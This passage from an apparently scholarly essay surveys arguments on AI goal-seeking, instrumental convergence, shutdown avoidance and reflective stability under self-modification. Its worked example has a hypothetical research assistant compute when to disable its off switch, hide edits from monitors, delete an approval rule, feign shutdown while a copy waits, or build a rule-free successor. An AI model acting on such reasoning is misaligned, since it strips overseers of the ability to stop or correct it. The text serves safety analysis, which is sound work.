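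The paper calls a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. In this sense, even a thermostat has a desire, to switch on the air conditioning at a certain reading, but an extremely unproductive one. AlphaZero's desire is to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. If it wanted to win chess matches in general, it might try to persuade people to play. The argument then runs:

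1. A general agent needs productive desires.
2. Without outside influence, an agent can gain new desires only from the desires it already has, combined with its beliefs.
3. A desire gained in this way is never more productive than the one it came from. The desire to win a game can lead to the desire to move a pawn, but not to a desire to make paperclips.
4. So a specialised agent cannot become a general one by itself, however intelligent it becomes.

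This is a good reason not to worry that a chess program will develop goals beyond chess on its own, but it is much less reassuring about language models. The paper allows that an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection, can give an agent new desires, and training is such an influence. Language models are also not specialised to begin with, because they learn from text about almost everything and developers train them on many sorts of task.

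The paper also describes a machine with the desire to "produce pig iron from iron ore". It looks specialised only because it isn't very intelligent. As it improves, it learns that there is ore under people's homes and plans to remove the homes. The paper describes building such a machine as an unlikely mistake, because its builders would have to give it a very general desire. Current assistants, however, accept instructions that are about as general.

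### The argument from coherence

A more ambitious argument is meant to show that competence alone leads to goal-seeking. It begins with self-defeating choices. Suppose an assistant prefers chip A to chip B, B to C, and C to A, and will give up an hour of computing time for any swap it prefers. It starts with A, gives up an hour to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has its original chip and three fewer hours of computing time. Such a series of trades is called a money pump.

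In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third option instead.
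- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The next step in the coherence argument is that agents that break these conditions are open to money pumps or similar losses, and that very capable systems will avoid such losses and so will act like maximisers of expected utility. Many writers conclude from this that such systems will pursue goals in the world and gather resources to achieve them. If so, a passive system would become less passive as it became more competent, whatever its makers wanted.

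Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects to the last step. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises it, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed. To construct such a function, let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action, and set *U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise. Whatever the system does, it gets the highest possible score. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser by this standard, and so is an assistant that waits silently for a request. Nobody could money-pump the assistant into doing more, because it loses nothing it values by waiting.

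In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about money pumps or losses of any kind. People need separate arguments to show that violating its conditions leads to losses, and Thornley thinks the argument for completeness fails.

For example, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, even when the egg comes with an extra dollar. If they were exactly indifferent, the dollar would make them prefer the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It seems to allow a money pump, since the person could swap the egg and dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, ending up a dollar poorer. They can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down, so they would keep the album after giving up the egg and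 dollar.

Thornley shows that this policy blocks every money pump against incomplete preferences. It also never forces the agent to choose against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Such an agent avoids self-defeating choices, yet no utility function over eggs, albums and dollars represents its preferences. An assistant could have a similar gap in its preferences between running another experiment and waiting for instructions, so a slightly better experiment would not make it prefer acting to waiting.

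Capable systems also probably won't remove every inconsistency in their preferences. A system open to a money pump loses nothing unless someone is in a position to run it, and checking every preference takes computing time. A company board that votes by majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even when each member's preferences are consistent, and companies with such boards survive in competitive markets.

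Grace (2021) defends a weaker form of the argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replying to Shah that coherence still exerts a pressure towards pursuing goals. This is plausible for a system that already cares about results to some extent, because such a system does worse by its own standards whenever it goes in circles, and training that scores results will penalise circular behaviour. But the pressure only affects a system that cares about results, and coherence doesn't explain why a system would. The explanation has to come from how people build and train it. Coherence therefore gives no reason to think that a truly passive system would become active on its own.

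### When the best plan is to become an agent

Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool may recommend creating an AI, and that this AI could be the tool itself, so its own advice would end its passivity. The tool is an intelligent resource available for any plan, and it may be able to improve. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and this plan gets better as the tool becomes more intelligent. This may not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated project that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

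The argument applies only if the tool represents itself as something it can use in a plan. A route planner doesn't represent itself this way, so it will never suggest giving itself control of the car. The goal must also be large enough to make an agent worth having. One reader objected in the comments that a tool told to do a finite task "and stop" would disobey if it created an agent to carry on. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, even if the plan turns it into an agent.

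A stronger objection is that finding a plan is different from carrying it out. The same reader pointed out that a tool does nothing by default. It can rank "make me an agent" above every other plan and then wait for the next question. Armstrong concludes that the tool is "motivated to make us make it into a agent", but it has a motive to get a high-scoring plan adopted only if its own score depends on what people do with its answer. Drexler's "if adopted" scoring rules that out. With that scoring, Armstrong's route still requires people to accept the plan.

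If the laboratory asks how to speed up its experiments, the tool could recommend a script that applies its suggestions automatically overnight, and the staff might accept the script without noticing what it does. Another reader asked Armstrong how anyone would keep people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

The objection is weaker for a tool that can modify itself. Suppose the laboratory's tool predicts which edits will speed up the training code, and the laboratory lets it rewrite its own scaffold and keep any version that predicts better. A version that runs a quick test before answering will be more accurate, so it replaces the old one. A later version starts running tests between questions, to have results ready when somebody asks. The tool has become active, although nobody chose that and the tool had no goal of becoming an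 agent. It was selected only for accuracy, and acting made it more accurate, which is Gwern's point about learning.

This hypothetical case is the clearest example of a system losing its passivity through its own changes. It depends on the tool having three permissions: to change its own scaffold, to keep changes because they score well, and to start programs without a request. The laboratory could withhold the third and still let the tool improve, as long as the tool cannot change its own permissions.

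## Whether a capable system would resist limits

Withholding a permission works only if the system does not get around the restriction. The laboratory can forbid its research assistant from starting programs without being asked, but if the assistant's goal gives it a reason to start them anyway, the laboratory has to guard against the assistant as well as its own carelessness. Some theorists think nearly every goal provides such a reason, including goals unrelated to power or survival.

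### The argument from instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with its final goals, which it pursues for their own sake. Both writers expected agents with very different final goals to share the same instrumental ones: surviving, keeping their goals unchanged, improving themselves and acquiring resources. (Goal preservation is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require it.) Applied to limits, the argument runs:

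1. The system is an agent that chooses whatever it expects to serve its final goals best.
2. Those final goals could be almost anything, however intelligent the system is.
3. For most final goals, the system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running and faces fewer restrictions.
4. An agent pursues whatever makes success more likely.
5. So agents with most final goals will avoid shutdown and restriction when they can.

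Bostrom calls premise 2 the orthogonality thesis. It rules out the hope that a system would cooperate simply because it was intelligent enough.

The research assistant example illustrates premises 3 and 4. Its full rewrite of the training code has an expected speedup of 4.6. Suppose there is a 25% chance that staff will press the off switch before the rewrite is finished, leaving the code unchanged, with a speedup of 1. The expected speedup then falls to 0.75 × 4.6 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.7. Disabling the switch would raise it by 0.9, back to 4.6, so the assistant has a reason to disable the switch even though its goal is only about speed. A ban on self-modification could also lower the expected speedup, if an improved version of the assistant would write faster code.

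### Counting reward functions

This argument leaves "most final goals" vague. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the phrase a precise meaning and proves a version of the claim. The paper uses Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and a reward function gives each state a value.

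For example, suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or move to a junction, from which it can go to any of three end states and stay there. The reward for each state is drawn independently at random from the same range, and the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. It will choose whichever of the four final states, counting shutdown, has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the highest, so shutdown is best one time in four. With 99 end states beyond the junction, shutdown would be best one time in a hundred.

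Even without an instinct for survival, an agent will usually avoid shutdown, because most of the outcomes it might aim for require it to keep running. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, where the game ends when a ghost catches the player. Most reward functions that could replace the game's usual score would still favour staying alive, because a living player can reach thousands of outcomes.

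The result also depends on the agent valuing later rewards. An agent that counted only its next reward would compare shutdown with the junction and choose shutdown half the time.

The theorem does not require rewards to be drawn at random. Turner and colleagues prove that for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them to the final states favour avoiding shutdown as favour choosing it. For example, four different rewards, such as 10, 4, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only six. "Most" therefore refers to the ways of assigning the same rewards to the states, with each assignment counted once.

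That is not a forecast of the rewards developers will use. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that one without bad incentives may be hard to find. Giving shutdown the highest reward doesn't help, because the agent would shut itself down at once and do no work. Developers need an agent that works until someone asks it to stop, so the reward has to depend on whether someone has asked.

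The theorem also assumes that the agent always chooses the best action, which trained systems rarely do. Turner's later paper with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), relaxes this assumption to cover a wide range of procedures that would choose a different outcome if somebody changed a setting, such as the goal. An assistant that picks the best end state only most of the time can still show the same tendency. The imperfection of real systems is therefore a weak objection, and a better one is that training does not pick goals at random.

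### Trained agents in new situations

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, take training into account, starting from the fact that it only partly determines what goal an agent learns. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end fitted this training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

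Krakovna and Kramar assume that a trained agent has learned some goal that fits its training. They then place it in a state it has never visited, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to more unfamiliar states. Training never reached any of these states, so shuffling their rewards doesn't change how the agent should have behaved in training, and the agent could have learned any of the resulting goals.

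In their model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states and collect their rewards repeatedly. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 10, and the agent could instead settle in one of three states with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 per visit. Suppose too that, with later rewards discounted, staying in a state is worth twice its reward for one visit. Shutdown is then the best choice, because the best alternative is worth only 6. If the 10 is swapped with the reward of any one of the three states, that state becomes worth 20 and shutdown is worth at most 3, so the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

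Every goal that favours shutdown can therefore be matched with three that favour staying on, and the proof shows that no two goals that favour shutdown share a match. If all the goals that fit the training are equally likely, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is at least 3/4. With *n* such states instead of three, it is at least *n*/(*n* + 1).

The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, since an agent that receives a negative reward at every step might prefer to stop early. It also assumes that the agent gives enough weight to the future. Its most questionable assumption is that all goals that fit the training are equally likely.

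Thorstad (2026) disputes this assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In Thorstad's example, someone who has learned not to steal is no more likely to steal an unattended albino snake just because nobody ever mentioned albino snakes, or because there are several other bad things to do with it. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. An assistant that has learned to stop when asked during one kind of task will probably stop during another. If so, a goal that favours stopping in the new situation is much more likely than one of its shuffled versions.

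This is a good objection to the figure of three in four, but it does not show that a system will generalise as its developers intended. The CoinRun agent generalised too, but from the wrong feature, even though its rewards in training were correct. An assistant that always stopped when asked might have learned to obey such requests, or only to stop when carrying on would earn a low score. These two lessons lead to different behaviour once nobody is scoring the assistant. Thorstad accepts that training systems on many shutdown requests could improve safety.

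Krakovna and Kramar also assume a drastic change of surroundings, in which the agent cannot return to any familiar state. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study small changes and get a more reassuring result. Suppose that in some setting every policy whose score is within ε of the best possible shuts down in fewer than *N* steps on average. Then in a sufficiently similar setting, every policy whose score is within ε/2 of the best possible shuts down in fewer than *N* + 1 steps on average.

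The exception is a policy that "plays dead" by moving to a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can escape. An arbitrarily small change can create such a state. For the research assistant, this might be a process that reports that it has stopped while a copy waits to restart.

The guarantee also weakens with each change a self-modifying system makes. Even if playing dead is impossible, the margin halves with each change, to ε/2 after one, ε/4 after two and about ε/1,000 after ten. The result therefore applies only if the changes keep getting smaller and the versions keep getting closer to optimal.

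### From useful to worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow separates premises 3 and 4, which can look like a single claim. Something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but he is not trying to become one, because the time it would take matters more to him than the money. When people say that an AI "will be incentivised" to avoid shutdown, they may mean that avoiding it would be valuable to the AI, or that it would be rational for the AI to try.

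The research assistant faces such a trade-off if disabling the switch is risky. Suppose staff will throw away its work if they notice, leaving a speedup of 1. If the chance of their noticing is *q*, disabling the switch is worth (1 − *q*) × 4.6 + *q* × 1 = 4.6 − 3.6*q*. Leaving the switch alone is worth 3.7, so disabling it is rational only if *q* is below 25%, even though having it disabled would always be useful.

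Gallow also tests the argument on an agent with random desires. These desires are not biased in advance towards any outcome, and how much the agent likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes another. In a single choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are, so it is as likely to prefer shutting down as staying on.

This is compatible with the one-in-four result because the agent at the junction can still choose among three end states. If it had to commit in advance to one of them, shutdown would be best half the time, as Gallow's result predicts. Gallow agrees that random desires favour acts that leave more choices for later. He denies that this amounts to a general bias towards survival or power, although keeping choices open may coincide with surviving or gaining power in particular decisions.

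A system that has been shut down makes no further choices. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, bases the best reply to Gallow on this fact. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about, including gambles between outcomes. An agent that survives can still do nothing, which gives roughly the same result as being shut down, but it can also do other things. Survival is therefore at least as good as shutdown for every goal and better for some, so an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose survival.

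Some increases in power expand an agent's options in every direction, and extra money or computing power might come close. Tarsney proves that almost any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose such an increase if it can do so without giving anything up, and will accept a small enough risk to get it. Information gained without giving anything up can't make an agent worse off either, because the agent can ignore it. The same is true of cognitive improvements that let the agent learn more from the evidence it already has, which gives some support to the claim that agents will want to improve themselves.

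Tarsney acknowledges that these results are idealised. If the assistant disables the switch and then does nothing, the result is not quite the same as if staff had turned it off, because the switch is broken and staff may want to know why. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that no general ranking by power can settle every choice, so in many situations a forecaster would still need to know the agent's goals. The claim that agents tend to avoid shutdown holds up against Gallow's criticism, but only as a tendency that drawbacks and risks can outweigh.

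### Enough resources, or as many as possible

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions premise 3 as it applies to resources. An action can make success more likely only in comparison with some alternative. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources serves almost any goal better than acquiring none, but this is worrying only if those are the agent's only two options. Dangerous behaviour would be predictable only if extreme amounts served most goals better than *moderate* amounts, and Sharadin thinks they don't. For example, a person who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

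Many limits would not interfere with a system's task. If an AI assistant needs 100 hours of computing time for its task, a cap of 200 hours gives it no reason to look for more. Sharadin suggests that people could guarantee every agent a moderate supply of resources, much like a basic income.

One reply is that shutdown leaves a system with no resources at all, so a system shut down before it buys the gum fails at even that modest goal. Once it has bought the gum, shutdown no longer affects the goal.

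The other reply is that people often give AI systems goals with no natural end. "Make this code as fast as possible" always leaves room for another experiment, so a cap of 200 hours may get in the way. This matters if such goals are common among those people assign, even if they are not common among all possible goals. Sharadin can fairly answer that this is no longer an argument about almost any goal. Still, it helps developers that the problem depends on the task, because a system has less reason to resist limits when its task has a clear end and an ample budget.

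### Agents that also care about people

The research assistant in these calculations has only one goal, speed. Thorstad objects that an AI system may have many final goals, including respect for people's wishes. Surviving may help the system achieve one goal, while what it does to survive may damage another. We then can't conclude that the system will resist shutdown unless we know how it weighs its goals.

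Suppose the assistant counts defying the staff as a loss of 2. Disabling the switch without being noticed is now worth 4.6 − 2 = 2.6, less than the 3.7 it gets by leaving the switch alone. So it doesn't disable the switch, even though being switched off would still interfere with its work.

The best reply is that the weight on respect for staff has to be large enough for whatever is at stake. If the rewrite had a 40% chance of making the code thirty times as fast, its expected speedup would be 12.6. Leaving the switch alone would be worth 0.75 × 12.6 + 0.25 × 1 = 9.7, and disabling it would be worth 12.6 − 2 = 10.6. The assistant would now disable the switch, even though it respects staff as much as before. The respect must also be of the right kind, because a system that has learned to avoid complaints may disable the switch if it expects nobody to notice.

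Thorstad is right that the argument for resistance needs a premise about weights, but so does any argument that relies on the system's respect for people. Tarsney, who defends part of the convergence argument, considers it unclear whether reliably removing unwanted tendencies from AI agents will be hard.

Thorstad points out that a shutdown request is also evidence that carrying on would be harmful, because people who ask a system to stop probably have a reason. An agent may then prefer to stop if it cares about that harm and trusts those people's judgment at least to some degree.

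Thorstad mainly disputes a stronger claim, that it is hard to build a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably permanent). An agent that sometimes resists being switched off might still stop in that case. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that sometimes disobeys but would not eat its owner. A catastrophe would ruin many of the things the agent could be trying to achieve, and even modest concern for people would count heavily against causing one.

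The theorems do not close this gap. Those who expect a catastrophe can answer that an agent could still achieve some goals after one. In Bostrom's example, a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi has no use for people once it can operate without them. Tarsney adds that harm could come from the means an agent uses to gain power, from people's loss of power, or from what the agent eventually does with the power it gains. Each possibility requires further assumptions about the agent's goals and abilities.

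But a laboratory has reason to care about much less dramatic resistance. If the assistant disables its off switch to protect an overnight run, staff have lost a limit they chose to impose, even if nothing terrible happens.

### Wanting to resist and being able to

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates three claims: that many goals favour seeking power, that training would reinforce such goals, and that AI systems could gain control of important sources of power. The theorems about shutdown concern only the first of these claims. Turner and colleagues themselves write that agents of the kind they study would generally prevent deactivation "if physically possible".

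To resist, the research assistant would need to know or guess that the switch exists, have some action that affects it, and have a good enough chance of success. If every action leaves the switch equally likely to work, the assistant's goal makes no difference to whether staff can turn it off, even if that goal ranks staying on above shutdown.

When the assistant does have a way to resist, greater ability can change its behaviour without changing its goal. In the original calculation, with no penalty for defying staff, disabling the switch was worth 4.6 − 3.6*q*, where *q* is the chance of detection. If that chance is 40%, disabling the switch is worth 3.16, less than the 3.7 from leaving it alone, so the assistant leaves it alone. If a later version is better at hiding its edits and the chance falls to 10%, disabling the switch is worth 4.24, so the assistant disables it.

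Gallow warns against assuming that gaining resources and power has little downside for a very intelligent agent, because what counts as a downside depends on what the agent wants. That is a fair point about time and effort, but the chance of detection depends on the system's skill and the laboratory's monitoring.

A test in which the system obeys is hard to interpret, because the system may have no wish to resist or may have judged that resistance would fail. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that a system with the wrong goals would behave well while it expected people to penalise bad behaviour, and that the resulting rewards would reinforce those goals. If that is right, training could strengthen the wish to resist while hiding it. The argument depends on the system already having such goals and being able to tell when people are likely to penalise it, so it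 describes a way training could go wrong, not a general result of training.

Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome could achieve its goal at least as well as it could from any other position, so the usual trade-offs between kinds of power would matter less. The present-day research assistant in the example is nowhere near that position. It can disable a switch, hide an edit or start a copy of itself, and the laboratory can make each of these harder without first determining the assistant's goal.

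Self-modification makes those barriers harder to maintain. A new version may find a way around monitoring that stopped the old one, and staff may weaken the monitoring themselves. For example, if the monitoring program slows down training and staff let the assistant edit it, they give the assistant a way to make itself harder to detect.

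## What survives when a system rewrites itself

Suppose the laboratory lets its research assistant edit its own scaffold and help train its successor. After a hundred changes, a limit may be gone even though no one on the staff decided to remove it. Staff can try to prevent the assistant from changing the limit. An assistant that kept the limit even when free to remove it would be safer still, a property known as reflective stability.

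### Judging a change by present goals

An agent considering a change to itself must judge the result by its current goals. Omohundro concluded that agents will protect their goals, since a future version with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an idealised agent never changes its utility function if it modifies itself only when the change strictly raises expected utility, as measured by that function. The agent already chooses the best actions by that measure, so a version with a different utility function can at most do equally well.

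The same calculation gives the agent a reason to drop anything that gets in the way of its goals. Suppose the laboratory requires staff to approve every experiment, and this rule is a line of text in the assistant's scaffold. The assistant's only goal is speed. With the rule, it expects a speedup of 4.6. Without it, the assistant could run 20 extra experiments and would expect a speedup of 6, so it deletes the line.

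If the rule is part of the goal, the assistant's utility is the speedup minus 0.5 for each unapproved experiment. The edited version would still reach a speedup of 6, but its 20 unapproved experiments would subtract 10, so the present assistant values the edit at 6 − 10 = −4 and keeps the rule. It also has no reason to delete the penalty from its goal, because a version without the penalty would run the same 20 experiments, and the present assistant would still subtract 0.5 for each.

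The penalty's effect depends on its exact wording and size. If it covers only experiments that *this version* of the assistant starts, a successor's experiments incur no penalty, and a successor without the rule is worth 6 again. The assistant would then follow the rule while building a successor that doesn't have it. The penalty can also be too small. If the 20 experiments would bring the speedup to 20, they would be worth 20 − 10 = 10, and the assistant would run them without approval even though the penalty survives in its goal.

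A rule outside the goal can survive if the assistant cannot reach it, for example because a separate server enforces it. The rule would still hinder the assistant's goal, so staff would have to block every way around it, including through the successor's design. Even a rule that doesn't hinder the goal can be lost. The assistant has no reason either to remove such a rule or to copy it into a successor, so the rule may disappear when somebody tidies the code.

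### Three ways to value a changed future

This reasoning assumes that the agent scores the future by its present goals and correctly predicts how a changed version of itself would behave. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Tom Everitt and three co-authors worked out what happens if either assumption fails. In their model, each action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any change at any time, which deliberately overestimates what real systems could do.

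One example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1. The question is whether the agent should type that command.

As an invented example, suppose each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, so a steady reward of 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in total. If the agent keeps playing well, it expects an average reward of 0.6, worth 6 in total. If it replaces its utility function, it will no longer care about winning and will average 0.1, worth 1 in total. Whether the agent makes the change depends on how it calculates the change's value.

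| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | How it expects to play after the change | Value of not changing | Value of changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | As well as before | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Carelessly | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because it judges the change by how satisfied its future self will be. This is the most dangerous of the three designs. In the worst case, the agent's only goal is then to stay switched on and keep receiving its perfect score, and it could be hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being shut down.

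The ignorant agent is indifferent to changes to itself. It does not consider that such a change will affect its later moves, so it may damage itself by accident, as a robot might drive into a rock and break its own computer.

Only the realistic agent avoids harmful changes. Everitt and his co-authors prove that if its first policy is the best one by its original utility function, every later policy will also choose the best available actions by that function. This goes further than the 2011 proof, in which the agent changed itself only for a strict gain, because this agent may also make changes that gain nothing but are harmless by its original utility function. Designers therefore don't need to penalise self-modification, which could discourage useful changes such as making the program run faster without altering its behaviour.

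The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a later policy might behave badly in a situation that the agent would never bring about. It also doesn't cover whether the agent would tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins, because that changes the agent's input, not its utility function.

The more serious problem for anyone who wants to limit the agent is that "best" means best by the *original* utility function. If the designers made a mistake in that function and want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. It may also remove useful habits that the function does not reward. For example, designers often make a learning agent try random actions now and then so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. A realistic agent may see these actions as wasteful and modify itself to stop exploring. Similarly, if its designers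 intended its goals to change as it learned more about what people want, it may modify itself to stop learning. In both cases, the designers added something outside the agent's utility function, like the line of text in the assistant's scaffold.

Current language-model agents fit none of the three designs exactly, since they don't compute the value of whole futures. An assistant is most like the ignorant agent if it shortens its own instruction file to save processing time without working out how this will change its later behaviour. It could lose a limit even if none of its goals conflict with that limit.

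### When an agent might change its goals

Goal preservation has exceptions even for a realistic agent. Everitt and colleagues note in their 2018 survey that an agent may want to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because other agents will then be more willing to make deals with it. Suppose a second laboratory's AI would lend our assistant computing time only if it could inspect the assistant's goals and confirm that the assistant would want to return the favour. An assistant that cares only about speed then has a reason to start caring about keeping agreements.

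The assistant still judges this change by its present goals, which in this case are better served if it changes them. The theorem about realistic agents excludes such cases by assuming that what the agent observes does not depend on how it has modified itself. If staff could read an assistant's goals reliably, they could use this exception by offering more computing time to an assistant that had made the approval rule part of its goal.

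*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* raises a different objection by disputing the usual view that abandoning a goal is irrational because it makes the goal harder to achieve. Instrumental rationality only requires an agent to take the means to goals it *has*. Once the agent has abandoned a goal, it isn't failing to pursue one of its own, so the paper concludes that there is no point at which the agent breaks this requirement.

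This objection may be right about what rationality requires, but it has little effect on predictions about a system built to choose the highest-scoring action. Such a system scores the option of abandoning its goal while that goal is still in place, so it will normally reject the option. The objection matters for systems built in other ways. If a language model gradually comes to pursue something new, that alone would not show that it had reasoned badly, and greater intelligence would not necessarily prevent the change.

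### Rewriting only on proof

A realistic agent has to predict what its changed self will do, which is hard if the change makes it more intelligent. If the agent could work out every decision its changed self would make, it would already be just as capable. It therefore needs a general reason to trust decisions it can't foresee.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, uses mathematical proof to decide when to rewrite itself. According to *2006* (2007), its initial software contains axioms (statements taken as given) about its own hardware and code, what it knows of its environment, and its utility function. The software also includes a proof searcher, which systematically goes through pairs of possible proofs and possible new programs. When the searcher finds a valid proof that switching to the new program would increase expected utility, the machine switches.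 The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher.

The proof must show that switching to the new program now is better than continuing to search for an even better one, not just that the new program beats the old one. *Gödel Machines* argues that every rewrite is therefore "globally optimal", meaning that the machine cannot get stuck with a small improvement that rules out a larger one.

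In such a machine, a limit written into the utility function survives unless the machine can prove that removing it is useful as measured by that same function. A limit elsewhere in the code lasts only until the machine proves that it would do better without the limit. The main practical difficulty is that useful proofs about a complicated world may be impossible to find, in which case the machine never changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-editing coding agent from the first section, is named after this design but uses benchmark tests instead of proofs.

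### Why a proof system cannot vouch for itself

There is also a difficulty in principle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). "Tiling" means that an agent approves the construction of a similar agent, which approves another, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Suppose the assistant takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, which here could mean that it leaves the off switch working. Before building a faster successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule, the assistant must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.

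The successor will act only when it has proved, from axioms the assistant already accepts, that the action is safe. But the assistant hasn't seen these proofs, because nobody has found them yet. To get from "the successor will have proved that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", the assistant needs the general principle that any statement provable from these axioms is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that the axioms cannot supply this principle without becoming useless.

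To see why, take any statement *S*, such as "wiping the disk is safe". Suppose the axioms imply that if *S* is provable, then *S* is true. Kurt Gödel's technique for constructing sentences that refer to themselves allows us to write a sentence *L* that means "if *L* is provable, then *S* is true". The assistant can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose *L* is provable. A proof can be checked mechanically, so "*L* is provable" is then provable too.
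2. *L* and "*L* is provable" together imply *S*. So if *L* is provable, *S* is provable.
3. The axioms imply that if *S* is provable, then *S* is true. So if *L* is provable, *S* is true.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is exactly the sentence *L*. The assistant has just proved it, so *L* is provable.
5. From steps 3 and 4, *S* is true.

The assistant has proved that wiping the disk is safe without using any facts about disks. The same steps work for any statement, including "wiping the disk is not safe" and "1 = 2". So if the axioms implied the general principle, they would imply every statement, and a proof of safety would mean nothing. By Löb's theorem, axioms of this kind can imply "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" only when they already imply *S*.

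The assistant can still use proofs in its own work, because it can accept the conclusion of a proof it has in front of it. The difficulty arises only when it has to approve proofs in advance, without seeing them. It could ask the successor to submit each proof for checking, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but the old version would then have to stay in charge of the new one indefinitely.

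### Partial ways round the obstacle

One way around this problem is to give each successor weaker axioms. If we take a set of axioms and add the claim that they never lead to false conclusions, we get a stronger set that can prove the original is reliable but can't prove the same about itself. An assistant that starts with five such additions can approve a successor with four, which can approve one with three. After five generations no additions are left, and the last system can't approve any successor. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, which is the wrong direction for self-improvement.

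Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found methods that avoid this loss. One adds a number, *k*, whose value the axioms leave open. The assistant may trust a proof by its successor as long as *k* is greater than zero, but it has to replace *k* with *k* − 1 in the conclusion. It can then show that a successor with the same axioms will be safe for *k* − 1 further steps. Since *k* can be as large as we like, the chain doesn't have to end at any particular point. But it is unclear what *k* would stand for in the world or why an agent should believe anything about it. Another method uses an endless series of proof systems, each able to trust the next, but in the version they worked out, the first system also implies that the standard axioms of set theory contradict themselves. The obstacle is therefore not absolute, but neither method provides a set of beliefs that anyone would choose for a working research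 assistant.

A more natural approach is to give up certainty. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this with proof sketches about agents that maximise expected utility. In that paper, an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that later self when it has the chance.

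Their simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, with a response for every situation it might meet. If its rewards depend only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, because it could have chosen the same behaviour directly. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent has made every decision in advance, so it never has to trust a later self whose decisions it doesn't know.

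In a more realistic version, the agent decides one situation at a time. It knows that its later self will use the same decision procedure, but not what that self will choose. Demski and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that this agent also never strictly prefers to modify itself. Each modification may change only one future decision and may not lead to further modifications, which rules out open-ended self-improvement. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

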